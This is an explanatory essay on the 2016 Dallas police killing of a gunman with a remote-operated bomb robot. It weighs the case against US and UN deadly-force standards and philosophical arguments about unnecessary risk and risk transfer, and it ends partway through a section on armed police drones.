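# Should police send a lethal remote-operated robot instead of an officer into a dangerous standoff?

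## The Dallas robot killing and the rules on deadly force by police

Early on July 8, 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, killed a gunman with about a pound of plastic explosive that a robot had carried down a corridor to him. It was the first known killing of its kind by a US police force. A person steered the remote-operated robot from a distance and decided when to set off the charge. The killing ended a standoff, an incident in which an armed or dangerous person refuses to surrender to police. Whether police should send such a robot instead of an officer into a standoff that may end in killing depends partly on what happened that night and partly on the existing rules on deadly force, meaning force likely to kill or seriously injure.

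### The night of July 7

Shortly before 9 p.m. on July 7, several hundred people were finishing a peaceful march through downtown Dallas to protest the recent police killings of two Black men, Alton Sterling in Louisiana and Philando Castile in Minnesota. Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran who had served in Afghanistan, parked beside El Centro College, a community college on the route, and opened fire on the police with a semi-automatic rifle. His first shots killed three officers. He killed a fourth outside the college, broke into the building, and shot a fifth from a second-floor window. Nine other officers and two civilians were injured. Johnson, who was also wounded and bleeding, ended up around a corner off a narrow corridor, about 30 feet from the officers of SWAT, the police department's tactical unit.

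Two later accounts describe what followed in the most detail. In 2021, the Dallas television station WFAA reconstructed the night from interviews and from police video that the city had tried to withhold. *Standoff* (Thompson, 2020), a book about the attack, follows Jeremy Borchardt, the SWAT explosives specialist who thought of the bomb and drove the robot.

A SWAT negotiator, Larry Gordon, talked with Johnson for about four hours. Negotiators normally work by phone from a safe room, but Gordon was in the corridor, and he kept moving so that Johnson could not aim at his voice. Johnson said he wanted to kill white officers, claimed to have planted bombs, and made clear he expected to die. When Gordon offered to let him speak to television crews, Johnson replied that he had "said enough with this rifle," as Gordon recalled in a 2026 interview, Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush*. The police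 chief, David Brown, has said the negotiation lasted two hours, while Gordon says four. Both are probably right, since Gordon kept talking while his colleagues built the bomb and moved the robot into place.

The team went through a series of other plans first. According to WFAA and Thompson, the officers rejected each of them for a stated reason:

- Waiting: Johnson could have charged down the corridor at any moment, and his rifle rounds went straight through the plasterboard walls.
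- Tear gas: many officers had arrived without gas masks, and Borchardt expected Johnson to come out shooting.
- Firing .50-caliber rifles through the wall: nobody knew exactly where Johnson was, and the building was full of police and possibly students.
- Sending officers down ropes or through the ceiling: too dangerous for the officers.
- Bringing the ceiling down on him: the structure was concrete and steel and would have needed a far larger bomb.
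- Mounting a shotgun on a robot: the robot was slow, and Johnson would probably have disabled it before it fired.

Borchardt had recently been using a robot borrowed from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives to place small charges on doors. He proposed using a much bigger charge, which would not need precise aim. His sergeant, Josh Hertel, at first refused. Hertel pointed out that SWAT normally worked with grams of explosive, and that a pound of it in a closed corridor might injure the officers or force them to pull back from a man they had "contained now." Borchardt answered that the department's orders let officers use any available weapon once they had grounds for deadly force, and that officers who walked down the corridor would die. Hertel then agreed, and Brown approved the plan.

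In CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016), Dallas police chief David Brown says his officers improvised the plan in "about 15, 20 minutes." Documents the department released later fit that description. According to MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot*, the only training material for the robot among them was a seven-slide presentation from 2003 with nothing about arming it.

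The officers steadied the charge on the robot's arm with a book from the college library. They told Johnson that the robot was bringing him a phone. Borchardt steered it down the corridor. On his screen he saw Johnson crouching with his rifle up, then almost lying down in front of the robot. Borchardt guessed that Johnson expected officers to rush in behind it. He pressed the detonator twice, and nothing happened. As he tried a third time, a teammate pressed a backup detonator and the charge went off, at about 1:30 a.m., four and a half hours after the first shots.

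Brown defended the decision from the start. The Los Angeles Times' *Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman* reports his statement that morning that police "saw no other option" and that the alternatives would have exposed officers to grave danger. He told CNN that he would do it again and that it "wasn't an ethical dilemma, for me." A grand jury later declined to bring charges.

### Was anyone in immediate danger at 1:30 a.m.?

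This is the fact on which most judgments of the case turn, and the public evidence does not settle it.

Several facts support the police. Johnson had killed five people and said he wanted to kill more. In CBS News' *Damage Shown From Blast That Stopped Police-Killing Sniper*, Joseph Hannigan, the college's police chief, estimates that Johnson fired about 200 rounds from the corridor. The Los Angeles Times reported that police sent the robot because he had suddenly resumed firing after hours of talk. Students and staff were also at risk. Hannigan told Aguilar, a student journalist, that about 58 of them were inside the college during the lockdown, most on the seventh and eighth floors. Some were still in the building when the bomb exploded, according to Schabner (2016) in *Dallas Shooter Planned Attack for Months, Took 'Opportunity' of Protests, Judge Says*.

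Other details suggest that the danger was less immediate. Thompson writes that SWAT had Johnson "at least somewhat contained" by about 10 p.m., more than three hours before the blast. By then the officers were putting up a chest-high wall of bullet-resistant panels and had placed another robot in the corridor as a camera, which let them move farther back. Gordon told NBC DFW in 2018 that his job was to keep Johnson talking, because Johnson was not shooting at officers while he talked. WFAA's account, which draws on the video, describes gunfire when officers first cornered Johnson but none in the minutes before the robot reached him. Searches of downtown afterward found no bombs.

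The negotiation transcripts and ballistic reports are the records most likely to resolve the conflict, but the authorities were still withholding both when KERA News (2018) reported the grand jury's decision. The fairest reading of the public evidence is probably that Johnson could have killed someone within seconds at any point, but that no one has shown he was about to do so when police detonated the charge.

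### How the machine works

Bomb-disposal robots first appeared in Northern Ireland in the 1970s, and US agencies took them up widely in the 1990s, according to WGBH (2016). The Dallas robot was an Andros Mark V-A1, made by Remotec, a subsidiary of the defense company Northrop Grumman. CNN's description, which relies on the manufacturer's documents, gives its weight as 790 pounds. It can climb stairs and pass through a gap two feet wide, and its arm, fully extended, lifts 60 pounds. (CNN also reports that the department bought it in 2008. MuckRock dates its arrival to May 2016, which fits better with Thompson's story of a recent loan and would mean that the crew had had it for about two months.)

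The robot's cameras send pictures to a screen, the operator responds with a joystick, the motors turn the wheels or move the arm, and the cameras show the result. The signals travel by fiber-optic cable, ordinary wire or radio, as Atherton explains in *Did The Dallas Bomb Robot Set A Precedent For Police?*. A two-way microphone lets the operator speak with whoever is near the robot. An operator who loses the link loses both the picture and the controls. Unless colleagues nearby can see or hear for themselves, the operator knows only what comes through that link about the room. Borchardt could see that Johnson was lying down, but he had to guess why.

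Machines differ in how much of this loop they leave to the person. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes a range that starts with pure remote control, as in Dallas. In assisted control, the person still steers, but the software helps, for instance by braking before a collision or closing the gripper around an object. With more autonomy, the person names a destination and supervises while the robot finds its own way. With the most autonomy, the person sets only a general goal, such as patrolling a parking lot, and the robot does the rest. A single robot may work in several of these ways on the same day.

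The important thing about an armed robot is who chooses the target and fires. An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A robot that drives itself to the end of a corridor and then waits for an officer to look, choose a target and shoot automates only the driving. The Dallas robot was not an autonomous weapon, because officers picked the target, steered the robot and pressed the detonators.

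### Four principles of force

Most legal and ethical argument about police killing draws on four principles. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who at the time reported to the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killings by states, stated them carefully in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2014).

Deadly force is necessary when nothing less harmful would avert the threat. If a man with a knife has locked himself alone in a shed and the officers outside can wait, shooting him is not necessary.

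Proportionality means that the harm done must not be excessive compared with the harm prevented. If police can stop a thief from escaping with a bicycle only by shooting him, shooting is necessary to catch him but still disproportionate. Heyns compares necessity to a ladder of force and proportionality to a limit on how high police may climb it. Only protecting someone from death or serious injury justifies deadly force.

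A threat is imminent when the harm is about to happen. A man aiming a loaded gun at his neighbor poses an imminent threat, but a man who says he will shoot his neighbor next week does not, and police have time to arrest him. Heyns treats imminence as one part of necessity and measures it in "seconds, not hours."

Precaution is the duty to plan an operation so that officers are less likely to need deadly force. Police who want to arrest a man with a house full of guns, for example, would meet this duty by waiting until he walks to his car instead of breaking down his door at night. Heyns cites *McCann v. United Kingdom*, a 1995 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Soldiers had shot suspected terrorists in the honest but mistaken belief that they were about to set off a bomb. The court did not hold that the shooting itself violated the right to life, but it ruled against the United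 Kingdom because the authorities had controlled and organized the operation badly.

### The American tests

US constitutional law includes only parts of these principles. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, governs police shootings because the Supreme Court treats them as seizures of the person.

*Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) arose after a Memphis officer fatally shot Edward Garner, 15, in the back of the head as the boy climbed a fence to flee a burglary. The officer was reasonably sure that Garner was unarmed, but Tennessee law allowed police to use all necessary means to stop a fleeing suspect. The Court found this too broad and held that an officer may use deadly force to prevent an escape only if he has probable cause, meaning good factual grounds, to think the suspect is a serious danger to someone's life or might badly injure the officer or another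 person. The officer must also give a warning where feasible.

*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the general test. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, went into a shop for orange juice to treat an insulin reaction, then hurried out. Police found this suspicious and injured him during the stop that followed. The Court ruled that judges must decide whether force was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight and with allowance for split-second decisions. The most important considerations are how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he was resisting or fleeing.

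Reasonableness is a looser standard than necessity, and lower courts have generally held that officers need not choose the least harmful option, so long as the one they choose is reasonable. Courts have also given little weight to whether police took precautions. Some used to look only at the moment of danger and ignore how the police had got there. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and told judges to consider the whole encounter, but it did not decide how far officers are responsible for a danger they helped create. States and departments may set stricter rules. Since 2020, California has allowed deadly force only when it is necessary to defend human life.

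By these tests the Dallas officers had a fairly strong legal case. Johnson's crimes were extremely grave, he still had his rifle, and he had refused for hours to give up. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that "any court would absolve these officers." The weakest part of their case may be the warning. An officer had told Johnson early on that things were not going to end well for him, but police told him the robot carried a phone. A court could well find that a truthful warning about the robot was not feasible, since Johnson might have shot at it or run at the officers.

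### The stricter international standard

A UN crime congress adopted the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials in 1990. Heyns describes them as widely accepted authority on what the right to life requires, but they are not a treaty, and American courts do not apply them as law. Under the principles, police should try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and governments should equip officers with protective gear and a broad range of weapons so that a gun is not their only choice. Under Principle 9, police may use firearms against a person only to meet an imminent threat of death or serious injury (or, in a few cases, to stop someone who poses a grave threat to life), and only when less extreme means are not enough. They may kill intentionally only when that is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life."

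Heyns reads the principle as covering bombs and drone missiles as well as guns, and he counts any use of bombs or missiles as intentional killing. On that reading, the Dallas charge had to meet the higher threshold. An officer who fires at an attacker's chest may say he meant to stop the man and hoped he would live, but someone who detonates a pound of explosive a few feet from a person can't really say that.

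It is debatable whether the Dallas killing met the threshold. Anyone who takes "seconds, not hours" literally will doubt it, because the team had time to design a bomb, argue about its size, build it and drive it down a corridor. The best reply is that the danger was continuous, since Johnson could fire through a wall without warning and the officers could not stay close enough to contain him without risking being shot. That is a good reply if the officers had no safer way to contain him, but Thompson's details about panels, concrete stairwells and a camera robot leave some doubt about that. A smaller complaint, about precaution, is that missing gas masks helped rule out tear gas, though it seems harsh to press this against officers who had raced to an ambush.

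### What the question is

The tactic has not spread the way many people expected in 2016. The Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (2023) reported that killer robots had hardly been in the news since. It attributed this to the price of the machines, often well over $150,000, and to how rarely police face a situation like Johnson's. Dallas police told the paper they were keeping the option. Isaacs and colleagues also found that police use of force by robot was still rare in 2023, though interest was growing. San Francisco's legislators, for example, approved lethal robots in 2022 but reversed themselves within days after a public outcry. Neither source gives a national count, so both could have missed a killing that drew little press, and neither covers the years since 2023.

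Asking whether to send a robot or an officer is too simple, because a robot can do several jobs and sending an officer is not always the alternative. A robot can look around a corner, carry a phone (San Jose police used one to deliver a phone and a pizza in 2015), release tear gas, or kill. In 2014, Albuquerque police used a robot to send gas into a motel room, and the man inside surrendered. In Blountville, Tennessee, in 2011, a tear gas grenade on a robot started a fire and the suspect got away. In Dallas, nobody seriously proposed sending an officer down the corridor, so the realistic alternatives to the bomb were waiting, gas and a shot through the wall.

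Police sometimes have grounds to think they may have to kill a person who will not surrender. The question is whether a remote-operated robot should then do the killing instead of an officer within reach of that person's weapon, given everything else the robot or the officer could do, including wait.

People who would send the robot argue that a police chief should not expose an officer to a lethal risk that a machine could take instead. Others see the robot as one more weapon, subject to the same rules as a rifle. A more restrictive view is that police should use the robot to look, talk and deliver gas or a phone, but never to kill. Some would ban weapons on police robots altogether, because they expect that if police are allowed to kill from a safe distance in emergencies like Dallas, the practice will spread to other situations.

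## The case for sending a robot instead of an officer

The best-known argument for sending a robot comes from the ethics of war. In 2010, when critics were asking whether armies may use armed drones at all, the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in his paper *Moral Predators* that armies often must use them. He reasoned that a commander who sends a pilot where a remotely flown drone would do just as well risks the pilot's life for no benefit.

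### The principle of unnecessary risk

Strawser starts from what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk, which the military ethicist Peter Olsthoorn quotes in *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022). Someone who orders a subordinate to accomplish a good goal must, "other things being equal," choose a means that does not violate justice, make the world worse or expose the subordinate to potentially lethal risk. The risk is acceptable only if it helps to accomplish the goal "in some way that cannot be gained via less risky means."

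The philosopher Ryan Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, lays the argument out in steps:

1. Anyone who sends soldiers after a justified goal must minimize the risk to them, unless that would sacrifice something more valuable.
2. Sending a drone usually puts soldiers at less risk than sending conventional forces.
3. Sending a drone usually sacrifices nothing more valuable.
4. So commanders sometimes have a duty to send a drone.

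Hardly anyone disputes the duty to minimize risk. Jenkins asks readers to imagine being the commanding officer and to find a reason for exposing soldiers to danger that serves no purpose. He also argues that a police department with a bomb-disposal robot would be wrong to send a person to defuse a bomb. Even a writer in the magazine Reason (2020) who wants legislators to prohibit machines from using force on people calls it "a good thing" that a robot can go to a bomb in an officer's place.

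It is also fairly clear that drones lower the risk to the side that uses them. Remote killing may harm operators psychologically, but Jenkins argues that this harm is surely smaller than what could happen to people sent in person.

Most of the dispute is over whether the drone sacrifices anything more valuable. The argument may fail if the drone kills more civilians than a raid would or makes governments readier to kill. Jenkins thinks the evidence on civilian deaths is unsettled. He replies to the second objection that making force politically easier to use is welcome where force is needed, as it was in Rwanda in 1994, and that each case needs its own judgment.

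The phrase "other things being equal" excludes any case in which the safer plan works less well, treats someone unjustly or does more harm overall. An essay in The Brooklyn Rail (2016) calls needless risk to military personnel negligent, but finds the obligation to remove soldiers from danger less compelling when their orders serve an unjust objective. Strawser himself adds that protecting people must not interfere with their ability to act justly. His support does not extend to machines that select their own targets, and in the UConn Today interview *Zeroing in on Drones* he insists on a human agent "who's morally responsible."

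The argument also cannot justify a killing, because it assumes the goal is justified and addresses only which means the commander should prefer. The *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, from a book Strawser edited, makes the related point that an objection to targeted killing is not necessarily an objection to remote weapons. But it concedes that remote weapons make targeted killing safer and easier to defend politically, which counts against them if targeted killing is wrong.

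### Gross's legal duty to use drones

Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, also concludes that there is a duty to use drones, but he bases it mainly on what armies owe civilians. *The New Way of War* (Gross 2016) begins with a commander planning an attack in a crowded city. The law of armed conflict permits some civilian deaths if they are not excessive compared with the military advantage. But even when the expected harm is proportionate, attackers must take "all feasible precautions" in choosing their weapons to avoid or minimize civilian harm. A drone can watch a target for hours and strike when few people are near. If it would kill fewer civilians than the other available weapons, Gross reasons, a commander who does not use it has not taken every feasible precaution.

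He admits that no treaty or settled custom requires drones, and he thinks a treaty requiring them is politically unachievable. He wants lawyers to derive the duty from the word "feasible" in existing law and work out its limits case by case. What is feasible depends on what an army owns, so rich states would have a greater duty than poor ones. The duty would not apply in open country with no civilians around. In some city fighting, an unguided weapon might even do less damage than a guided missile.

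Gross leaves hard questions open. If only states that own drones have the duty, a state could avoid it by never buying any. If the duty includes owning drones, he asks, must states that have the technology share it with those that don't? And if the enemy jams the drone's signal, may the attacker use ordinary bombs instead, or must it call off the attack?

The closest equivalent in policing to Gross's duty is the duty of precaution, which protects the suspect as well as bystanders. Sending a robot with a camera or a phone would usually satisfy this duty, but sending one with a bomb would do so only if every other feasible plan put more lives in danger. A village police force that can't afford a robot hasn't neglected the duty, but a city force that leaves its robot in the garage while officers approach an armed man on foot probably has.

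### From soldiers to police

Christian Enemark points out in *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing* (2021) that governments must protect the human rights of their officers, which they do through training, equipment and careful planning. He argues that replacing an officer with a drone is consistent with that duty if the drone does the job at least as well. *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011) makes a similar point about soldiers, arguing that expecting them always to put the mission and the safety of noncombatants before their own lives "denies soldiers their right to life." Police officers have that right too, and a chief who sends them into danger is as responsible for them as a commander is for soldiers.

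Officers knew the job was dangerous when they took it, but that doesn't mean they agreed to face danger for no purpose. A firefighter agrees to enter a burning house to look for a child, but a fire chief may not send her into an empty one. Officers' acceptance of danger matters when the risk benefits someone else, and Strawser's principle already allows for that. Under the principle, the Dallas negotiator's presence in the corridor was justified only if talking to Johnson from there could do something that a phone could not. It may have, since Johnson kept talking for hours.

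Enemark adds a reason apart from the officer's own interests, which is that protecting officers can reduce the force they use. The UN's Basic Principles call for protective gear so that officers have less need of weapons. He reports that police in Northern Ireland used far less force after they received body-length shields and fireproof overalls. An officer at a screen has even less to fear, so need not shoot in panic, though whether remote operators make fewer mistakes is a separate, empirical question. But because shields and overalls are not weapons, the Northern Irish case is better evidence for robots that protect officers than for robots that kill.

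The analogy with war is weakest when applied to the gunman. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers without warning, and may endanger civilians considerably if military necessity requires it. Police may do neither, Enemark writes, because their task is to protect fellow citizens from each other. A cornered gunman is still one of those citizens. A plan that makes the target's death more certain is often better for an army, but it is worse for a police force unless nothing else will stop him in time. So a police chief will less often find that other things are equal between sending a robot and sending an officer.

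Sending a machine also removes some ways to avoid killing someone. According to Enemark, an officer at a screen can't grab someone's arm, handcuff them or accept a surrender on the spot. He thinks an armed drone would probably be justified against a lone sniper in a tall building who is firing on a crowd, with no bystanders near him. With a hostage-taker, he prefers an armed officer on the scene, who can judge the man up close and negotiate, and is less likely to hit the hostages.

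### One standoff, three versions

Suppose a man alone on an upper floor of an office building is shooting at people in the street, and the police have grounds to kill him. An officer could go to the doorway and fire, or an operator could send a robot with a rifle there and fire the same shot at the same moment, with the same accuracy and after the same warning. The officer would face, say, a one-in-twenty chance of being shot first, while the operator would face none. Sending the officer would benefit nobody, so the chief should send the robot. Strawser's argument is strongest in this case and is hard to answer.

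Now suppose the robot carries a bomb instead of a rifle, and a cleaner is hiding behind a thin wall next to the gunman. If the blast has a 10% chance of killing her, sending the robot spares an officer a 5% risk but puts twice that risk on her. She did nothing to cause the danger and never agreed to face it. The chief should look for another plan, and may have to ask for volunteers.

In the last version there is no cleaner, and the gunman has stopped shooting. Officers behind ballistic shields at the end of the hall are talking to him. Suppose that continuing to talk carries a 2% chance that he kills an officer and a 50% chance that he gives up, and that otherwise the police have to shoot him. The bomb would almost certainly kill him. In a hundred such standoffs, the bomb would save about two officers and kill about fifty gunmen who would have surrendered. To prefer it, the chief would have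 to value one officer's life as much as about twenty-five gunmen's. Giving the gunman's life less weight is defensible, because he created the danger and can end it by putting down his gun. Giving it that little weight is much harder to defend, especially if a robot with a camera and a microphone could take the officers' place in the hall and remove most of the 2% risk.

The figures are invented, and a real chief would have to guess at them under pressure. Which version the Dallas case resembles depends on disputed facts. If Johnson had just resumed firing and could hit someone through a wall at any second, the case is fairly close to the first version, although a bomb is a cruder weapon than a rifle. If he was lying wounded around a corner and still talking, it is closer to the last. Either way, the bomb removed the risk to the officers containing Johnson rather than to an officer walking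 down the corridor, since nobody was seriously proposing to send one.

### How police leaders make the case

Police chiefs who argue publicly for lethal robots talk less about officers than Strawser does about soldiers. The clearest example is the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), which followed the city legislators' first vote to allow them. Chief William Scott called the use of robots in potentially deadly situations "a last resort option." He said mass violence was becoming more common and police needed "to be able to save lives" if it came to the city.

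The department said it had no plans to put guns on its robots, which it had acquired between 2010 and 2017 and used mainly for bombs and hazardous materials. But in extreme circumstances, a robot could carry an explosive charge to break into a building where a violent or armed person was putting lives at risk. Only the chief or one of two named senior deputies could authorize the potentially deadly use of a robot, and only to save innocent lives.

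Scott's "last resort" is compatible with Strawser's duty to send the machine first if the two answer different questions. Scott's phrase concerns whether police should use force that may kill, which they should almost never do. Strawser's principle applies only in the remaining cases, when police must choose whether to send a robot or an officer.

The statement is weaker in its description of the charge. The department said the explosive would be used to "incapacitate or disorient" a dangerous person, while admitting that it could kill. Its rules classed such a charge as an intermediate force option, or in a higher category if it caused serious injury or death. A small breaching charge may well leave the person alive, but Heyns would count any use of it as intentional killing. The department's categories are also not much help to a commander, who has to decide whether to use the charge before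 knowing how badly it will hurt someone.

Some people outside the police also accept the argument for the Dallas robot. David Klinger, a criminologist at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, told Scientific American (*Are Robots Still Just "Tools" When They Are Used to Kill?*) that he saw no problem with it and that such robots suit many situations where an officer's life is at stake. A philosopher and military veteran argued in UT News (*Ethical questions must be asked about use of police robot*, 2016) that the Dallas operation was unlike drone strikes, which he compared to assassinations. He also thought self-defense was the wrong question, because Johnson claimed to have planted bombs and so threatened the whole city. The threat to the city is a better defense of the killing than officer safety alone, but it depends on how seriously police could take the bomb threat by then.

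### Is it unfair to kill without risk?

Many people feel that there is something shameful about killing a person who can't strike back. Shortly after the September 11 attacks, the writer Susan Sontag suggested that "cowardly" was a better word for those who kill "from beyond the range of retaliation" than for the hijackers. Olsthoorn, who quotes her, also cites reporting that people in parts of Pakistan regarded drone strikes as dishonorable. A Taliban commander there claimed that each strike brought him three or four suicide bombers, so this feeling can have consequences even for people who don't share it. Sparrow (2013), in *War without virtue?*, connects such debates with a "warrior code," a special morality for members of the armed services.

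The usual reply is that force is not a sport. Olsthoorn explains that war should be fair in the sense that both sides obey its rules, but those rules do not require an even match. He discusses the poet Robert Graves, who decided in the First World War not to shoot an enemy soldier he saw bathing. The political scientist Yvonne Chiu thinks soldiers who hold back like this make a category mistake, because war does not have to give anyone an equal chance. Sparing an easy target may even prolong the war and lead to more deaths.

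The complaint is also old. Gross recalls a captain in the *Iliad* who boasts that he does not fight at a distance, and a church council that in 1139 forbade the use of archers and slingers against Christians. Knights hated such weapons partly because a commoner could use them to kill a knight from safety. Jenkins makes the same point with modern examples, arguing that anyone who condemns drones as unfair should also condemn cruise missiles and long-range artillery, which few people do.

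The objection that it is unfair to kill without facing risk is even weaker against police than against soldiers. Nobody thinks a police sniper must expose himself to a bank robber's fire. Police normally try to arrive with more people, better armor and more guns than the suspect, and it would be reckless not to. The worry about soldiers rests on a serious theory, which the legal scholar Paul Kahn has called the paradox of riskless warfare. It holds that soldiers may kill each other because each threatens the other, so an army that faces no danger loses the ordinary justification. Robert Simpson (2015), who examines Kahn's claims, explains that soldiers in that position would have to behave more like police. Police may kill only to protect someone from death or serious injury, and because that person can be a hostage or a passerby, the justification has never depended on mutual risk.

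Other critics compare remote killing to execution. In *Just War Contra Drone Warfare*, Hall argues that a drone strike is hardly war, because only the people on the ground risk being killed. He compares this to the police of Birmingham, Alabama, setting dogs on Black protesters during the civil rights movement. Hall suggests that the white authorities would rather risk dogs than white officers, and that what a government sends in place of its own people shows how much it values the people on the other side.

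The example of police dogs attacking protesters is powerful, but it does not support a general conclusion about sending substitutes. The protesters posed no danger that called for force, and sending officers instead of dogs would not have made the attack just. Sending a robot to a bomb also shows that a city values its officers more than its machines, and people do not object to that. The word "execution" does fit one kind of police killing, that of a person who is no longer a threat. Such a killing is wrong because it is unnecessary, and it would be just as wrong if an officer did it at close range.

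### Who ends up carrying the risk

A more serious objection is that sending a robot may move the danger from the officer to somebody else. The sociologist Martin Shaw calls this risk transfer, and Olsthoorn illustrates it with NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia during the Kosovo war in 1999. About 500 civilians died and no one on NATO's side did. The military ethicist Martin Cook observed that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, where the pilots would have been in greater danger.

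The just war theorist Michael Walzer would forbid that trade. He holds that soldiers must not only avoid aiming at civilians but also try to keep them alive, "accepting costs" to themselves within limits. In *Arguments against Drone Warfare* (2016), Harry van der Linden objects to drones partly on this ground. He doubts that killing without risk is wrong in itself, but thinks drone warfare wrongly puts the protection of troops above the safety of civilians.

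Olsthoorn argues that drones may remove the trade-off between the pilot's safety and that of civilians. A drone can fly lower and slower than a manned aircraft because nobody is aboard, and its crew may see more clearly who is on the ground. If so, sending a pilot would put both the pilot and civilians in more danger, and the only gain would be a display of courage. He thinks soldiers are defined by "the restraint with which they exercise violence," which describes what people want from police at least as well.

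But he grants that this reply assumes a manned strike would otherwise take place. States also use drones where they would never have sent a pilot, and drones kill more civilians than no attack would. How precise the drone's missile seems also depends on the comparison. Hall cites the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who compares the missile with other weapons for killing a particular person. The missile has an estimated kill radius of 15 meters, compared with about 3 for a grenade, so soldiers with grenades would be more precise but in more danger.

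Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) that the crucial moral question about weapons that act without an operator is whether they redistribute risk fairly. That is a good test for police robots too. Police can fairly shift some risk from an officer to the gunman who created it, as long as the force remains necessary, but not to a neighbor or a hostage. The standard is stricter than in war, because police should not put innocent people's lives at risk when they use force.

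By that test, the Dallas bomb compares well with the rejected plan of firing rifles through the wall, since a charge placed next to Johnson was probably safer for everyone else. It compares less well with a rifle shot from an officer who could see him, though that officer would very likely have been shot. If the alternative was to keep Johnson talking, the bomb reduced the danger to the officers in the corridor but meant setting off a pound of explosive in a college with people still inside.

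## Whether police may still kill when no officer is in danger

When American police kill someone, they usually do it to protect an officer. Jennifer Page's *Defensive Killing by Police* (2023) reports that the criminologist Franklin Zimring found this in over 95% of police killings, a figure that covers both officers defending themselves and officers defending colleagues. A robot sent in an officer's place removes much of the danger to officers, so it may also remove the most common reason for killing.

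Some people think a robot is just one more weapon, so if police may use a rifle to kill a man, they may use a robot. Others reply that police may kill only to avert a threat to someone's life, and that a man who threatens a robot threatens only property.

### The robot as one more weapon

Ryan Calo, the law professor who said that any court would absolve the Dallas officers, thinks the killing disturbed people mainly because the method was strange. People accept that police sometimes have to kill, but they expect them to use a gun. *Why It's Legal for Police to Kill With a Robot* (Roberts, 2016) reports Calo's view that people would have been just as uneasy if the officers had used a knife or dropped an anvil on Johnson. *Was using the Dallas robot bomb legal?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, similarly says that if police have good reason to think a person is about to kill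 others and that only his death will stop him, they may try to kill him, "whether with a rifle or a bomb-carrying robot."

In *Use of robot to kill Dallas gunman spurs debate over killer tech* (Stanford Center for Internet and Society), Calo makes the best argument that police may still kill when no officer is in danger. He compares the robot to a human sniper, who may shoot a bank robber to save a teller even if the robber has no way of hitting the sniper.

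The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which often sues police departments, takes the same view of the law. In *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, its policy analyst Jay Stanley (2016) writes that the choice of weapon "does not necessarily change the constitutional calculus." He says that whether police use a robot, a pistol or a fist, judges must ask whether the person posed an imminent threat to others and whether deadly force was a reasonable last resort. He makes an exception for weapons, such as chemical weapons, that cause suffering that shocks the conscience or are so unreliable that they will probably hurt other people. He may overstate how strict the law is, since lower courts have generally not required deadly force to be a last resort.

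Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, discussed San Francisco's plans for lethal police robots in UVA Today's *Killer Robots Have Been Approved to Fight Crime* (2022). She pointed out that an officer would steer the robot and decide whether and when to set off the explosive, so it would be easy to trace the killing to a human decision. But she suggested that departments might want more cautious rules for robots than for officers, because a suspect can't kill a robot.

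In *Focus on Human Decisions, Not Technological Ethics of Police Robots*, Calo warns against pretending that robots are the same as other tools. He thinks people should ask whether it was legitimate to kill Johnson instead of incapacitating him, since "robots could do either." A police rifle can do little except shoot someone, while a robot can carry a phone, a camera, gas or a bomb. A judge could therefore apply the same test to both and reach different answers, because police with a robot have more ways to avoid killing.

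### Why a threat to a robot is different

Opponents argue that police may not kill a man to stop him from wrecking a robot. Police may use deadly force only to prevent death or serious injury, or to stop a dangerous suspect from escaping. If only the robot is within his reach, he can wreck an expensive machine but can't hurt anyone.

The robot also changes what police can reasonably try first. An officer facing an armed man may refuse to rely on an electric shock weapon because she could die if it fails. If a robot's operator uses one and it fails, the department loses some equipment and the operator can try something else. Engineers could also build robots that withstand gunfire and hold a person until officers arrive. The robot's grip might break his arm, and gas and shock weapons sometimes kill, but a bomb is much more likely to kill him than any of these.

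The lawyer Yana Welinder, in *Police Robots Could Reduce the Use of Deadly Force*, makes the same point in terms of imminence. She expects robots to make some threats "less immediate" and so give police fewer occasions for deadly force. Her example is the Albuquerque motel standoff that police ended by sending in a robot with gas. She adds that a suspect taken alive can have a fair trial. She does not condemn the Dallas killing, because she thought too few details were available to judge it.

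Prosecutors have treated a robot as less than an officer at least once. Calo told Roberts about a man who fired a shotgun at a robot that police had sent to confront him and was charged with resisting arrest, not assault. The law professor Elizabeth Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, concludes that if courts regard robots merely as property, police robots should not defend themselves against human attackers. She mainly discusses future robots that make their own decisions, and she leaves open whether the law might one day protect them somewhat as it protects animals. She also considers letting a person authorize proportionate less-lethal force to save a robot from destruction. There is little reason to allow more force than that to protect a remotely operated bomb-disposal robot.

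Hardly anyone would openly defend killing a man to save a robot. But the argument against killing him is doubtful if it assumes that he can harm only the robot. Bullets that miss the robot can go through a wall, and a man who shoots at a robot may well shoot at the next officer who appears. His attack on the robot does not justify killing him, but it is evidence of how dangerous he is to people nearby.

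### Enemark's "tele-present" officer

Enemark examines the problem in more detail than either side. His 2021 article is about small armed police drones, which no police force was then known to have used violently. He calls the officer who controls such a drone "tele-present," meaning that she sees the scene through a camera from somewhere safe. He tests her use of force against the UN principles of necessity, proportionality and precaution. He sets aside the principles of legality and accountability because they mostly concern procedure.

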